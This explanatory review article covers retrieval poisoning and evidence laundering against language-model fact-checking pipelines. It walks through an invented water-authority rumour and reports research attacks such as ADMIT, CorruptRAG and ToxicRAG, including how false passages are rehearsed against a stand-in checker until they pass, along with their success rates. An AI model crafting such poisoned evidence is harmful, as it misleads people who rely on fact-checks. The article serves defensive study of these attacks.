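# Retrieval poisoning and evidence laundering in fact-checking with large language models

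## How a language-model fact-checker works and where false evidence enters

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a factual claim is true. Most current systems rely on a large language model, which searches the web or a stored collection of documents, reads the results and returns a verdict with a written justification. The verdict depends on the documents the system finds, and two kinds of manipulation exploit this. Retrieval poisoning means placing false or manipulated text where the search will find it. Evidence laundering means passing one source through copies, rewrites, summaries or citations until it looks like several independent ones.

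A fact-checking pipeline is a chain of steps that leads from a claim to a justified verdict. It is usually divided into three steps: identifying the claim, retrieving evidence and producing a verdict (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025, *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*). Real systems have more steps. CheckThat!, a recurring research competition, starts with spotting claims worth checking and looking for existing fact-checks. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) reports that in the latest round the software must also write the full article that a professional fact-checker would publish.

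Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) connects the search to the model. A program looks up passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. Without retrieval, a model has only what it learned in training, which doesn't include recent news. In *DEFAME*, Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2024) collected 300 claims from fact-checks published after the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4o ended. GPT-4o alone judged 35.2% of them correctly. Inside DEFAME, a pipeline that adds web and image search, it judged 69.7% correctly. But retrieval also lets anyone with a website put text in front of the model.

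### An invented example

Suppose a fact-checker receives the claim that the Tarnbeck water authority hid a failed lead test. The town, the claim and all the documents below are invented. Within the example, someone made the story up and published it on a page made to look like a residents' campaign. That page is the origin, and the five reports that take their content from it are its descendants.

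| Document | Where its content comes from |
|---|---|
| Fabricated page (the origin) | Nothing; the attacker invented it |
| News item | Rewords the fabricated page |
| Translation | Renders the fabricated page in another language |
| Wiki paragraph | Cites the news item |
| Forum summary | Condenses the fabricated page |
| AI-written digest | Merges the news item and the forum summary |
| Official record | The regional regulator's own measurements |

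The official record shows that a lead test took place and that the result was within the legal limit. Six documents support the story and only one contradicts it, but all six come from a single fabricated source.

### From the claim to a set of passages

The pipeline first establishes what it has to check. When the claim's date is known, DEFAME's web tools drop pages published after it. Braun and colleagues added this rule to keep their tests fair. It would also exclude pages that someone plants in response to a claim, but not pages that an attacker publishes before starting the rumour.

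Next, the model splits the claim into sub-claims. The Tarnbeck claim has four: a test took place, it failed, the authority knew, and the authority withheld the result. *INFACT* (Rothermel, Braun and colleagues, 2024) presents InFact, a system that writes ten key questions for each claim and searches separately for each question. InFact won the 2024 round of AVeriTeC, a competition on real claims from fact-checking organisations. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes two similar systems, ProgramFC and SAFE. ProgramFC retrieves evidence for each sub-question and uses a program to combine the verdicts. SAFE splits a long text into atomic facts, runs a Google search for each and rates them one by one. Information about a source can't be lost at this step because no passages have been retrieved yet, but searching separately for each of the four sub-claims can return the same story four times.

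The model then writes search queries. DEFAME keeps a list of the actions it has already taken to avoid repeating them. The list records searches but not where the evidence originated, so if two differently worded queries both lead back to the fabricated page, the results count as two separate finds. For each web search, DEFAME takes the top three pages from Google, so three pages derived from the fabricated Tarnbeck page would fill a search. InFact takes up to five pages.

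Competition systems mostly search a fixed collection instead of the live web. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) reports that 13 of 16 system papers used the organisers' knowledge store. For one of these systems, described in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC*, Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2024) cut each of the roughly 1,000 documents stored for a claim into chunks of at most 2,048 characters and attached the web address to each chunk. A second model turns every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In the 2025 version, which Ullrich and Drchal (2025) describe in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, the embedding covers only the chunk's text, and the address stays in the metadata for later use. A paragraph from the regulator and one from the fake campaign page are therefore ranked on their wording alone.

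The system fetches the 40 chunks closest to the claim and keeps ten. To avoid ten versions of one paragraph, it picks them one at a time by a rule called maximal marginal relevance:

score = λ · Sim(passage, claim) − (1 − λ) · (highest Sim between the passage and any passage already chosen)

Sim is the similarity of two embeddings and λ is 0.75, so closeness to the claim weighs three times as much as novelty. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the fabricated page has already been selected. The reworded news item has similarity 0.80 to the claim and 0.90 to the fabricated page, so it scores 0.600 − 0.225 = 0.375. The official record, a table of measurements, has similarities of 0.55 and 0.40, so it scores 0.4125 − 0.100 = 0.3125 and ranks below the near-copy despite its smaller penalty. A heavier penalty would not fix this, because it would also lower the scores of independent reports. Metales,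 Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that embedding models rate independent reports of an event nearly as similar to the original as rewrites of it.

### From passages to a verdict

Many pipelines condense the evidence they find before they judge it. DEFAME adds a short summary of each search result to a running report. In HerO 2, the 2025 runner-up, one model summarises each document into a paragraph and then rewrites the paragraph as the answer to a question (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025, *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*). The paper's prompts for these two steps contain the text, the claim and the question but no web address, so any information about the source has to come from the page's own text.

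Sometimes that is enough. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a page about a supposed letter from Sean Connery to Steve Jobs mentions that the letter came from a satirical website, and both rewrites keep that detail. The Tarnbeck page contains no such disclosure. The model would rewrite the pages derived from it as several short answers in its own words, removing the shared phrasing that might have revealed the copying. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) similarly observes that when agents pass reports to one another, each summary may make it harder to recognise that they rely on the same evidence. A pipeline that summarises evidence before judging it may therefore launder some of that evidence itself.

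The judge model is the language model that reads the evidence and decides the verdict. In the 2025 AIC CTU system, which won that year's round, it receives ten numbered sources, each with its web address and the neighbouring text, up to about 60,000 characters in all. In a single pass, it writes up to ten questions with answers, gives one source number for each answer, and rates four possible verdicts (supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting evidence) from 1 to 5. The system chooses the verdict with the highest rating. The judge model has the web addresses again, but an address only identifies the site hosting a passage. It doesn't show that the wiki, the newspaper and the forum all got the story from the same place. If the search finds every Tarnbeck page, six of the ten sources will contain the false story.

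The order of the passages matters too. Bernardelle and colleagues placed a block of correct evidence at different positions in inputs of up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments), padded with an encyclopaedia article about llamas. Five open models judged claims more accurately when the evidence was near the beginning or end of the input. The padding was irrelevant to the claims, so the experiment did not test how the models would handle correct evidence surrounded by competing false evidence.

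Other systems judge passages one at a time. In *TRUST Agents* (2026), the model labels each passage as supporting, contradicting or insufficient and gives it a confidence score. A later step combines the labels. Overall confidence rises when several high-quality passages agree, and weak or poorly matching passages count for less. Five Tarnbeck descendants would therefore raise overall confidence as long as each looked sound on its own.

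The pipeline then combines the answers to the sub-claims into one verdict. If the answer to "did the test fail?" rests on the news item and the answer to "did the authority know?" rests on the wiki paragraph, the verdict appears to have two sources. DEFAME has no fixed list of questions. When the evidence is insufficient, it returns to the planning stage, for up to three rounds, and each round is another chance to retrieve a planted page. Splitting a claim can also help expose false evidence. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checker that, when checking the Connery letter, generates a sub-question about the kind of source that first published it, which leads directly to the satirical site. None of the four Tarnbeck sub-claims concerns where the story began.

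The last step is the justification. DEFAME's includes hyperlinks, and the system in *RW-Post* (2026) cites numbered items of evidence. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026), the final answer has a field for the level of the source, but references are optional. Links let a reader check that a page contains what the justification attributes to it, but they do not show whether several pages had the same author. DEFAME comes closest to checking for a shared origin with images, since its reverse image search can find earlier uses of an image, but none of its six stages does the same for text. Duplicates could also affect how these systems were scored. Ullrich and Drchal recall that teams could raise their result under AVeriTeC's old metric by submitting duplicate evidence.

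### What the attacker can do

The person behind the Tarnbeck story can publish web pages and edit sites open to everyone, such as wikis and forums, but cannot alter the model, its instructions, the search engine or the regulator's record.

An attacker needs only modest powers because the evidence comes from outside the fact-checking system. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (Yajima, Oka and Okubo, 2026) classifies 32 risks of automated fact-checkers, including adversarial evidence poisoning. Its diagram of DEFAME places the search engine outside the system boundary, along with the external tools and models. The developers can choose which results to keep, but they can't control what the web contains. Restricting the search to one reputable site offers only limited protection. The pipeline in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), for example, takes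 its evidence from the five most relevant Wikipedia pages, and Wikipedia is open to editing. Blocking forums also leaves a gap, because although DEFAME skips Reddit and X, which forbid automated access, it can still retrieve a news story that repeats a Reddit post.

He and colleagues assume an attacker who also knows nothing about the system's design, but who can submit the claim beforehand and read the verdict and justification to learn which evidence to contradict. This assumption is plausible because there are public fact-checking bots on social media. However, the success rates the researchers measured apply to a better-informed attacker than the one in Tarnbeck.

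*Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2023) distinguishes two basic kinds of attack. Planting adds text that supports the false verdict, while camouflaging makes existing evidence so vague that the system can no longer decide. The Tarnbeck attacker could camouflage the evidence in a wiki article, though the record would remain.

### Relevance, credibility and independence

A verdict needs evidence that is relevant, credible and independent. A passage is relevant if it bears on the claim, and credible if there is good reason to trust it on the matter. Two reports are independent if their authors gathered their information separately. A fact-checker can judge relevance and credibility one passage at a time, at least roughly. Independence is a relation between passages, so reading the wiki paragraph alone won't reveal that it repeats the campaign page.

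Pipelines handle relevance best, since ranking is built on it, and give less attention to credibility. Braun and colleagues admit that DEFAME relies on a diversity of results and on the search engine's own checks. *OpenFC* (2026), an open-web agent, instructs its model to prefer "credible, relevant, and clearly dated sources", but this instruction does not mention independence. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives its agent written guidance modelled on human expertise, with one file that ranks sources in four tiers of reliability and another that gives criteria for source independence. Separating the two is right, but the agent can apply the independence criteria only if it can find out where each page got its information, and it can rarely learn that from a web address.

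A fact-checker also can't rely on a text's own statement of its source. Anyone can type a label such as "according to the regulator", and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that whoever controls the text can reproduce whatever extra weight the label earns. Metales and colleagues add that software can measure similarity in wording and use it to estimate whether one report derives from another, but neither the measurement nor the estimate establishes that two reporters worked separately or that the claim is true. Different outlets may also collude on a lie without copying one another.

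### How poisoning and laundering combine

Poisoning by itself gets a false page into the results, but the page stands alone on an unknown site and contradicts an official record. With laundering, the story also appears in the newspaper and the wiki, which look more reputable, and the number of pages makes it look corroborated. Laundering also helps retrieval, because six texts in different words and two languages match more queries than one does. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) cites work by Lee and Kim on this combination in RAG, where passages with varied vocabulary create false corroboration and evade filters for near-duplicates.

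"Evidence laundering" is not a settled term. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) uses it differently, for a compromised computer that puts a valid digital signature on false evidence. Other papers use "false corroboration", "double counting" or "circular reporting" when one source appears to be many. Laundering evidence does not require a conspiracy. The Tarnbeck attacker may have written only the first page, and the journalist, the translator and the wiki editor may all have acted in good faith.

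Abdelnabi and Fritz closed their 2023 talk by proposing to make fact-checkers sturdier by having them consult multiple credible sources and detect circular verification. A pipeline that only consulted multiple sources could accept a claim because a newspaper and a wiki both support it, even if they cite each other.

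## Getting a false page retrieved and believed

A false page changes a verdict only if it meets two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the search returns the page among the few passages the judge model will read. The persuasion condition is that the judge model, having read it, gives the verdict the attacker wants. Researchers measure the outcome as the attack success rate, the share of targeted claims on which the attacker gets that verdict. For an attacker with a single page, the rate is a product:

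attack success rate = (share of claims for which the search returns the page) × (share of those claims on which the judge model then gives the attacker's verdict)

If the search returns the false page for 60% of claims and the judge model reaches the wrong verdict because of it on half of those, the attack succeeds on 30% of claims.

The two conditions can conflict. A page that repeats the claim word for word ranks well but gives the judge model little reason to believe it. Adding convincing detail makes the page more believable, but it also adds text unrelated to the search query, which can lower the page's rank. The Tarnbeck page has to resemble a query about a failed lead test closely enough to rank, and outweigh the regulator's measurements if the search returns those too.

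### The first attacks

Abdelnabi and Fritz distinguished planting evidence from camouflaging it, and illustrated both with the claim that Yoo Jae Suk hosts the television show *Weekly Idol*. The genuine evidence named two other people as hosts. When they planted a sentence naming Yoo, the system returned "supported" even though the genuine sentence was still there. To camouflage the evidence, they rewrote the genuine sentence to mention only a comedian and a rapper, and the system answered that it lacked enough information. Editing or adding a few sentences was enough to make fact-checkers less accurate. The researchers developed these attacks before ChatGPT appeared, and they noted that newer models made the attacker's job easier.

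The attacks on RAG that followed rely on planting, which needs only a place to publish.

PoisonedRAG (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) stated the two conditions for question answering. Each poisoned text has one part that matches the question, so that the search returns it, and another that argues for the false answer. In the version that needs no access to the search system, the matching part is the question itself. The standard attack can plant several such texts for each question, so the model may have little else to read. A fact-checker is a harder target, because a search on a claim usually also finds genuine evidence about it.

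### Poisoning a search that also finds the truth

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, tested whether an attack could succeed despite that genuine evidence. Their attacker can add a few short, readable passages to the collection but cannot see or query the fact-checker. The passages are not allowed to contain instructions to the model, so they have to work as false evidence.

The attack, also called ADMIT, makes up for the missing access by testing false passages on a stand-in fact-checker. The attacker collects genuine evidence that contradicts the desired verdict and gives it to the stand-in. A language model then writes a false passage of at most 50 words. If the stand-in doesn't give the desired verdict, the language model receives that result and revises the passage, up to 50 times. The attacker also adds search phrases related to the claim to the start of the passage to help it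 rank.

Rehearsal can find a weak point in the genuine evidence. For the false claim that Amsterdam is not the Dutch capital, flat denials failed. The passage that worked conceded that Amsterdam is the constitutional capital but emphasized The Hague's role as the seat of government, which the genuine evidence also mentioned. By the same logic, a false result for the Tarnbeck lead test should be easier to get believed than an invented test, because a test did take place. The method is also cheap. In a trial on 100 claims, 41 succeeded against the stand-in on the first draft and 65 within five drafts, at an average cost of 1.3 US cents per successful passage.

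The main experiments used four collections. FEVER, which covers general knowledge, and Climate-FEVER each had about 5.4 million passages. HealthVer had about 7,000 and SciFact about 5,200. From each collection, Wu and colleagues took 100 claims, 50 that the unpoisoned system had supported and 50 that it had refuted, and tried to reverse the verdicts. A change to "not enough information" counted as a failed attack. They tested eleven judge models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, all released by early 2025.

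With one poisoned passage and a limit of five passages, the attack reversed between 23% and 67% of verdicts, depending on the model and dataset. The average is about 46%, slightly below the "above 50%" in the paper's text. The search returned the poisoned passage almost every time, so in nearly all the failed attacks, the model received the passage but did not reverse its verdict.

With a limit of ten passages, the average was about 50%, so five more passages from the clean collection gave no protection. One likely reason is that a clean passage may not contradict the false one. For a SciFact claim about infant eczema, for example, the clean evidence printed in the paper is about calcium signalling inside cells.

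The abstract gives a much higher success rate, 86%, at a poisoning rate of 0.93 × 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to five poisoned passages in FEVER's 5.4 million. The 86% appears to come from tests in which the attacker planted five passages and the judge model read five, so almost all the text it read was poisoned. Five passages make up about one in a thousand of SciFact's collection. The size of the collection affects retrieval, but persuasion depends on which passages the search returns. When the judge model read five poisoned passages and five clean ones, the success rate was 80% for open-weight models, 67% for reasoning models and 65% for commercial ones.

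Poisoned passages were usually easy to get retrieved in these collections. Embedding-based retrievers found an average of 82% of them without the added search phrases and 96% with them. BM25, an older method that ranks by shared words, found them all. The exception was Contriever on HealthVer, whose claims contain typing errors and informal phrasing. Contriever ranked a lone poisoned passage in the top five for only about 56% of these claims, which limits the attack's success however persuasive the passage is.

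The attack's success depended heavily on what the judge model had learned in training. On FEVER, the attack succeeded on 52% of claims that the model judged correctly both with and without search, 75% of claims where those two answers conflicted, and 98% of claims that neither the model nor the search could settle. A local rumour such as the Tarnbeck story is close to this last group if the search misses the official record, since a model is unlikely to have learned anything about the rumour.

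### How the defences fared

Wu and colleagues tested several defences. In one, the judge model gave a verdict on each passage separately, and the majority verdict was used. With five poisoned passages among ten, this raised the attack success rate from 63% to 93% on FEVER and from 82% to 98% on SciFact. When the model reads a poisoned passage alone, it sees nothing that contradicts the passage, and a clean passage that barely concerns the claim may not produce a useful verdict. Two methods that first grouped similar passages and then judged each group did better, but the attack still succeeded on 33% to 62% of claims.

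Checking the text for signs of fakery failed. A classifier trained on real and fake news labelled nearly all the poisoned passages as real. A filter for unusual wording scored 0.23 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, so it tended to rate the genuine passages as more unusual than the poisoned ones. Attacks also worked against an agent that searched in several steps. Their success rate ranged from 37% to 65% across the datasets with one poisoned passage per claim, and from 88% to 94% with five.

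A model's explanation might still alert a human reader to a false verdict. Wu and colleagues report that every successful attack produced a justification that fitted the false verdict, but one of their examples contradicts this. In it, o1-mini answered "refuted" to the true claim that Florida is the only state bordering both the Gulf of Mexico and the Atlantic, then explained that only Florida borders both.

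The assumption most likely to fail on the open web is that the attacker can write straight into the collection. A real page must get into a search engine's index before it can compete with established sites, and the search engine can rank it on more than its wording. The attacker also knew the exact claim in advance. The judge model read only text, whereas some real systems also give the model the web address, publisher or date, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. These details might help the model spot a false page on an unknown site, but they would help less against a false sentence in a respected wiki.

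### One document and a story of changed knowledge

CorruptRAG, an older and simpler attack, labels the contrary sources as outdated and presents the false statement as the latest finding. Wu and colleagues compared it with ADMIT on GPT-4o. With one poisoned passage among ten, CorruptRAG did slightly better on HealthVer and SciFact and clearly better on Climate-FEVER, but much worse on FEVER. With two poisoned passages, ADMIT did better on all four. When the attacker has only one passage, giving the model a reason to dismiss the other evidence may therefore be as effective as rehearsing the attack at length.

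*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) expands this reason into a story. In up to about 220 words, each document gives the accepted answer to a question, describes invented events that overturned that answer, and attributes the new answer to a list of institutions. The attacker tests the document on a language model and revises it up to twice, but has no access to the system under attack. Lu and colleagues allowed the attacker one document per question and tested the attack on questions from three collections, using four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

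ToxicRAG succeeded on 86–91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74–80% from HotpotQA and 61–63% from MS-MARCO. These figures are higher than ADMIT's for a single passage, but the first two come from tiny collections, while the original collections contain millions of passages. The Natural Questions test used only 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 poisoned documents, so nearly half of the collection was poisoned. The HotpotQA test used 200 genuine passages and 100 poisoned ones.

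MS-MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, was a harder test of retrieval. A poisoned document reached the top five for only 66% of questions. Since the attack succeeded on 61–63%, it must have worked nearly every time the search returned one. Retrieval was therefore the main obstacle here, whereas for ADMIT it was persuasion. Lu and colleagues also expanded the HotpotQA collection to 100,000 documents and found that ToxicRAG's success rate varied less with collection size than that of a basic version of CorruptRAG. This partly answers the objection about size, though the web is still far larger.

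The experiment also shows that an attack's success depends on more than ranking first. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG, which Lu and colleagues had limited to one document per question, put a poisoned document first for 90% of questions but succeeded on only 30–46%. ToxicRAG put one first for 47% of questions and succeeded on 86–91%. The ranking figures are only a rough guide because they count any poisoned document, including one meant for another question.

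ToxicRAG's lead over its rivals is less certain. It beat the strongest of them by at most 11 percentage points, in single runs on separately drawn questions. Its success rate against one model was 88% in the main test on Natural Questions but 71% in the comparison of retrievers, with what appear to be the same settings. This 17-point gap between two runs of the same attack makes an 11-point lead hard to interpret. The tests also covered only short questions and small models, and Lu and colleagues left defences to later work.

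A ToxicRAG document backs its false claim with the agreement of many institutions, all invented by one author. Naming 25 institutions instead of 5 made little difference to its success, but the experiment didn't test a version that named none, so it can't show how much the first five contributed.

### Persuasion without competing evidence

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed the retrieval step. They produced 4,800 false claims by distorting real news articles at three levels of subtlety, and gave each claim invented supporting evidence. One model role drafted the evidence, a second flagged conflicts with well-known facts, and a third rewrote the text to remove the conflicts. The model under test then rated its belief in the claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

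For the subtlest claims, GPT-5 gave an average rating of 1.94 without evidence. The first drafts of the false evidence lowered it to 1.72, but rewriting them raised it to 3.57 after one round and 3.91 after three. Across seven model configurations, belief scores rose by 93% on average, and a single piece of refined evidence raised GPT-5's score by 85.4%. These percentages are increases over low starting scores, not attack success rates. Still, 3.91 is well above the midpoint of the scale, and GPT-5 is newer than any model that Wu and colleagues tested.

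The effect held for real misinformation as well as invented claims. With refined evidence, GPT-5's average belief in falsehoods from 16 misinformation datasets rose from 1.65 to 3.02. When Wan and colleagues asked for practical advice, such as whether to get vaccinated, adding the false evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations.

It is less clear whether step-by-step reasoning makes a model easier to fool. Qwen-turbo rated the subtlest claims 4.05 when it reasoned and 3.36 when it didn't. Wan and colleagues suspect that a reasoning model builds on the premises it receives instead of checking them. But in the ADMIT tests with one poisoned passage among five, the attack succeeded on about 48% of claims against reasoning models, compared with 50% against open-weight models and 37% against commercial ones. These groups differ in many other ways, so the Qwen-turbo comparison is better evidence,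 but it covers only one model.

The belief study is a limited guide to the open web because the model received the false evidence without a search and without genuine evidence beside it. A careful human with no other information might also believe a plausible report more than an unsupported claim. The study shows how persuasive refined evidence can be when nothing contradicts it, as when a fact-checker's search finds only the attacker's pages.

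Wan and colleagues also tried a defence in which another model first describes the intent behind the evidence and adds a warning. When GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, GPT-5's average for the subtlest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. To check that models can recognise intent, they had GPT-5 classify the false evidence, and it labelled about 99% as supporting the claim. Genuine evidence would also support a true claim, so this check doesn't show that a model can tell deception from honest support.

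### Misleading pages that no one planted for the test

Ordinary online posts can mislead a fact-checker even if no attacker wrote them for that purpose. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, collected 2,648 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and used Google to find 16,331 related documents on Reddit. They labelled 1,812 of the documents misleading, 2,685 supporting (helping a model reach the correct verdict) and the rest irrelevant. The misleading ones often contain partial truths but omit or slant important facts.

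The researchers compared models given no documents, documents retrieved by a search, and the documents linked to each claim. Every RAG system they tested did worse with misleading documents than the same model without retrieval. Accuracy fell further with the linked documents than with the retrieved ones, so the imperfect search accidentally gave the models some protection.

The labelling method makes this result less surprising. Zeng and colleagues gave a language model a fact-checking task and labelled each document by its effect on the model's answer. A document could therefore be labelled "misleading" because it misled a model, and the later tests partly confirm that the label transfers to other models. The collection also consists only of Reddit posts, whereas a search of the whole web could return newspapers and official records. PolitiFact's verdicts are public, so models may have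 learned some of them in training, which would favour the test without retrieval.

In DEFAME's tests, by contrast, search roughly doubled GPT-4o's accuracy on claims from after its training. The two findings are compatible because retrieval helps most when the model lacks the answer and the search finds good evidence, but can do harm when the model already has the answer and the search returns slanted posts. A model that lacks the answer also has the least knowledge to contradict false evidence. Ignoring retrieved sources is therefore no defense on new claims, since the model needs them to find the answer.

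### How far one passage goes

Wu and colleagues repeated their attack with one to five poisoned passages per claim. The table gives the attack success rate for GPT-4o, averaged over the four datasets.

| Poisoned passages planted | Judge model reads 5 passages | Judge model reads 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 38% |
| 2 | 56% | 54% |
| 3 | 64% | 61% |
| 4 | 66% | 64% |
| 5 | 84% | 68% |

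One false passage was enough for more than a third of these claims, and the second brought the largest gain in the ten-passage tests. These figures do not isolate the effect of repetition, because each added false passage also replaced a clean one, and the attacker's model wrote each passage separately instead of copying the first.

The last row shows how much displacing clean evidence matters. When the judge model read five passages, the fifth poisoned one usually pushed out the last clean one, and the success rate rose from 66% to 84%, or from 61% to 85% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the judge model read ten passages, five clean ones remained, and the fifth poisoned passage raised GPT-4o's rate by only about four points. One genuine passage can therefore considerably hinder an attack, so an attacker gains a lot by filling every place. A DEFAME search has only three places. He et al. designed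 their attack to exploit the separate sub-questions that some pipelines search for.

A single poisoned passage may fail when most of the other evidence contradicts it. In one failed attack, a passage cited a supposed leaked government report to support the claim that the sea level around Tuvalu isn't rising. The model o1-mini mentioned the report but still refuted the claim, explaining that most of the other evidence described a rise. A model's explanation doesn't prove what drove its verdict. But if the number of passages on each side did matter, the attacker could have improved the odds by adding passages, without writing a more convincing report. In Tarnbeck, if the search returned only the fabricated page and the regulator's record, there would be one passage on each side. If it also returned the news item, the wiki paragraph and the forum summary, there would be four passages against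 the regulator's one.

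## How one source comes to look like several

The three extra Tarnbeck passages add no new information, so a fact-checker that could detect their common origin would count the story once. Whether it can detect that origin depends on what happened to the text between the fabricated page and the search results.

### Seven kinds of copy

Suppose the fabricated page dates the failed test to 3 March, gives a lead level of 31 micrograms per litre and quotes a former employee by name. The table lists seven ways of copying such a page, roughly in order of how well they hide the story's origin.

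| Kind of copy | What changes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Reprint | Outlet and web address, often the date and byline | All the wording |
| Edited reprint | The same, plus the credit line, the opening or the ending | Most sentences, word for word |
| Paraphrase | Nearly all the wording, and the apparent author | Names, figures, dates, often the quotation |
| Translation | Every word, sometimes the spelling of names | Figures, dates, the order of events |
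| Summary | Length, wording, most of the details | The main claim, perhaps one figure |
| Citation by a trusted site | The reputation behind the claim | The claim and a link one step back |
| Published AI answer | Wording, date, author, sometimes the facts themselves | The main claim, sometimes a link |

A plain reprint is easy to recognise when compared with the original because the wording is the same, but a later date can still make it look like a follow-up.

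Editing a reprint may remove the credit that identifies its source while leaving most of the text unchanged. Metales and colleagues trimmed 200 news articles the way newspapers trim agency stories. They deleted the place line and the agency credit, dropped the first line and cut the last 30%. The median overlap with the original, measured in five-word sequences, was still 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing the two texts would reveal the copying, but a reader who has only the edited version would not see the agency credit.

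Paraphrasing defeats this comparison. When the researchers had a language model retell the same articles as a different newspaper would, with every fact, name and number intact, the median overlap fell to 0.04. Shared facts don't prove that one article came from another, because two reporters at the same press conference also come away with the same names and figures. A shared invented detail is better evidence. If the attacker made up the 31 micrograms, a second page with that figure almost certainly took it from the first, directly or through others. But a fact-checker that is still working out whether the story is true has not yet established that the figure is invented.

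Translated copies of a message have almost no words in common, so a comparison of their wording is unlikely to match them. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) documents one message from an outlet called Radio Prima that Telegram channels reposted in several languages. Searches in two languages could each find a version of such a message.

A summary leaves out details that readers could use to check the story. If the Tarnbeck forum summary mentions only "dangerous lead levels", readers can't use the figure to match it to the fabricated page, or compare that figure with the regulator's. The AI-written digest is even harder to trace because it merges two texts derived from that page, so it doesn't closely resemble any single earlier text.

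Citation also hides the origin. The wiki paragraph cites the news item in a footnote, but readers trust the paragraph because it is on the wiki, and few follow the footnote and then look for the newspaper's own source. If the newspaper later cites the wiki in a follow-up, the result is circular citation, in which the two support each other and the fabricated page is hidden from readers.

An AI answer can combine all these changes and also add false details. In *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) tested four chatbots months after fact-checkers had exposed fake videos of rock stars criticising the Armenian prime minister. In 11 of 24 answers, the chatbots confirmed that internationally known artists had criticised him. Gemini named a musician and an actress, but the journalists found no such statements by either.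 If someone published that answer, a later search would find a report with names that never appeared in the videos, so it would look like separate reporting.

The journalists did not follow any answer back into search results, so this last step is a plausible risk that they did not measure. When a search engine displays the answers itself, the step does not require another publisher. *Russische Medienfälschungen* (Wannenmacher, 2026) describes one such case from NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online. A fake article was attributed to the French magazine *Le Point*, and three days later Google's AI summary presented it as genuine.

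### Copying inside the pipeline

One page can also look like several sources after the search has found it, even if no attacker or editor has done anything. A long page yields several chunks, and each can take one of the ten places in the judge model's input. If the chunks keep their web address, as they do in the AIC CTU system, a program can easily correct for this by counting pages instead of chunks.

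Summaries are harder to trace, because prompts such as those in HerO 2 leave out the web address. An agent that works in several rounds also keeps notes. Suppose it reads the fabricated page in the first round and notes that reports mention a failed test in Tarnbeck. If it finds the same page in the second round, it may treat the page as confirmation of its note. With long-term memory, a stored conclusion about one claim could return weeks later as evidence for another.

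The best measurement of this problem comes from computer security. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies language models that help analysts work out what a suspicious program does. The attacker who writes the program can plant misleading text in it. Several analysis tools then display that text in different forms, such as a list of strings and reconstructed source code, and each display enters the system as a separate record. Santos-Grueiro calls the result false corroboration.

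He ran three tools on 16 programs and had two language models draft reports from the combined records. A simple checking rule accepted a claim if the draft cited enough suitable records, and it accepted the false claim in all 32 drafts. In half of the drafts, the records showed a single location in the program, and in the other half they showed different locations with a common ancestor. For eight of the programs, he also gave the models the output of one tool at a time, and no draft then had enough records for the rule to accept the false claim.

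All three tools worked correctly, so more accurate tools would not have helped. But the rule was designed to count records, and a judge model that reads the evidence might behave differently. Santos-Grueiro also tested whether an old guess in a stored note would later be treated as a confirmed finding. No model proposed treating it that way, so the danger from memory remains hypothetical in his experiments.

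Developers are responsible for copying inside the pipeline, and they can track it because the system had the page's address when it fetched the page. Copying on the open web may leave no such record, and perhaps no one noted that the Tarnbeck newspaper and the forum drew on the same page.

### Most copying is innocent

News organisations often copy one another for ordinary reasons. Metales and colleagues measured this copying in CC-News, a public archive of news articles. They randomly sampled 200,000 English articles published by 6,877 outlets from 2017 to 2019, and used software to find near-identical text at different outlets. The software linked 37,705 of the articles (18.9%) to a near-copy at another outlet, forming 12,243 copy chains. Most chains covered only two outlets, but 835 covered more than five, so copies of one article could fill every result in a small search.

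The researchers then classified 150 of the linked pairs by the reason for the copying:

| Reason | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Wire copy: both outlets ran the same news-agency story | 52 |
| Shared ownership: titles of one media group exchanged articles | 40 |
| Syndication: an outlet licensed a column or report from elsewhere | 22 |
| Press release: both outlets reproduced the same statement | 8 |
| Aggregation: one outlet republished another's article | 1 |
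| Detector error, such as matching login pages or standard disclaimers | 27 |

Readers are most familiar with wire copy, but shared ownership and syndication together account for more pairs. They are also harder to spot, since a reader may not know that two local papers belong to the same company.

The true share of copied articles is probably higher than 18.9%. The sample held only about 28% of the archive, so the sources or copies of many articles were missing, and the software could not recognise paraphrases. The 27 errors would make the true share lower, but when the researchers removed text that recurred across many articles, the share of correct pairs in the labelled sample rose from 82% to 97% and the overall figure stayed at 18.9%. An AI assistant drafted the classifications. Two researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing its drafts, and they agreed every time on whether one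 text depended on the other. The articles date from before newsrooms and spammers could use a language model to rewrite a story in seconds, so paraphrases may make up more of the copying now.

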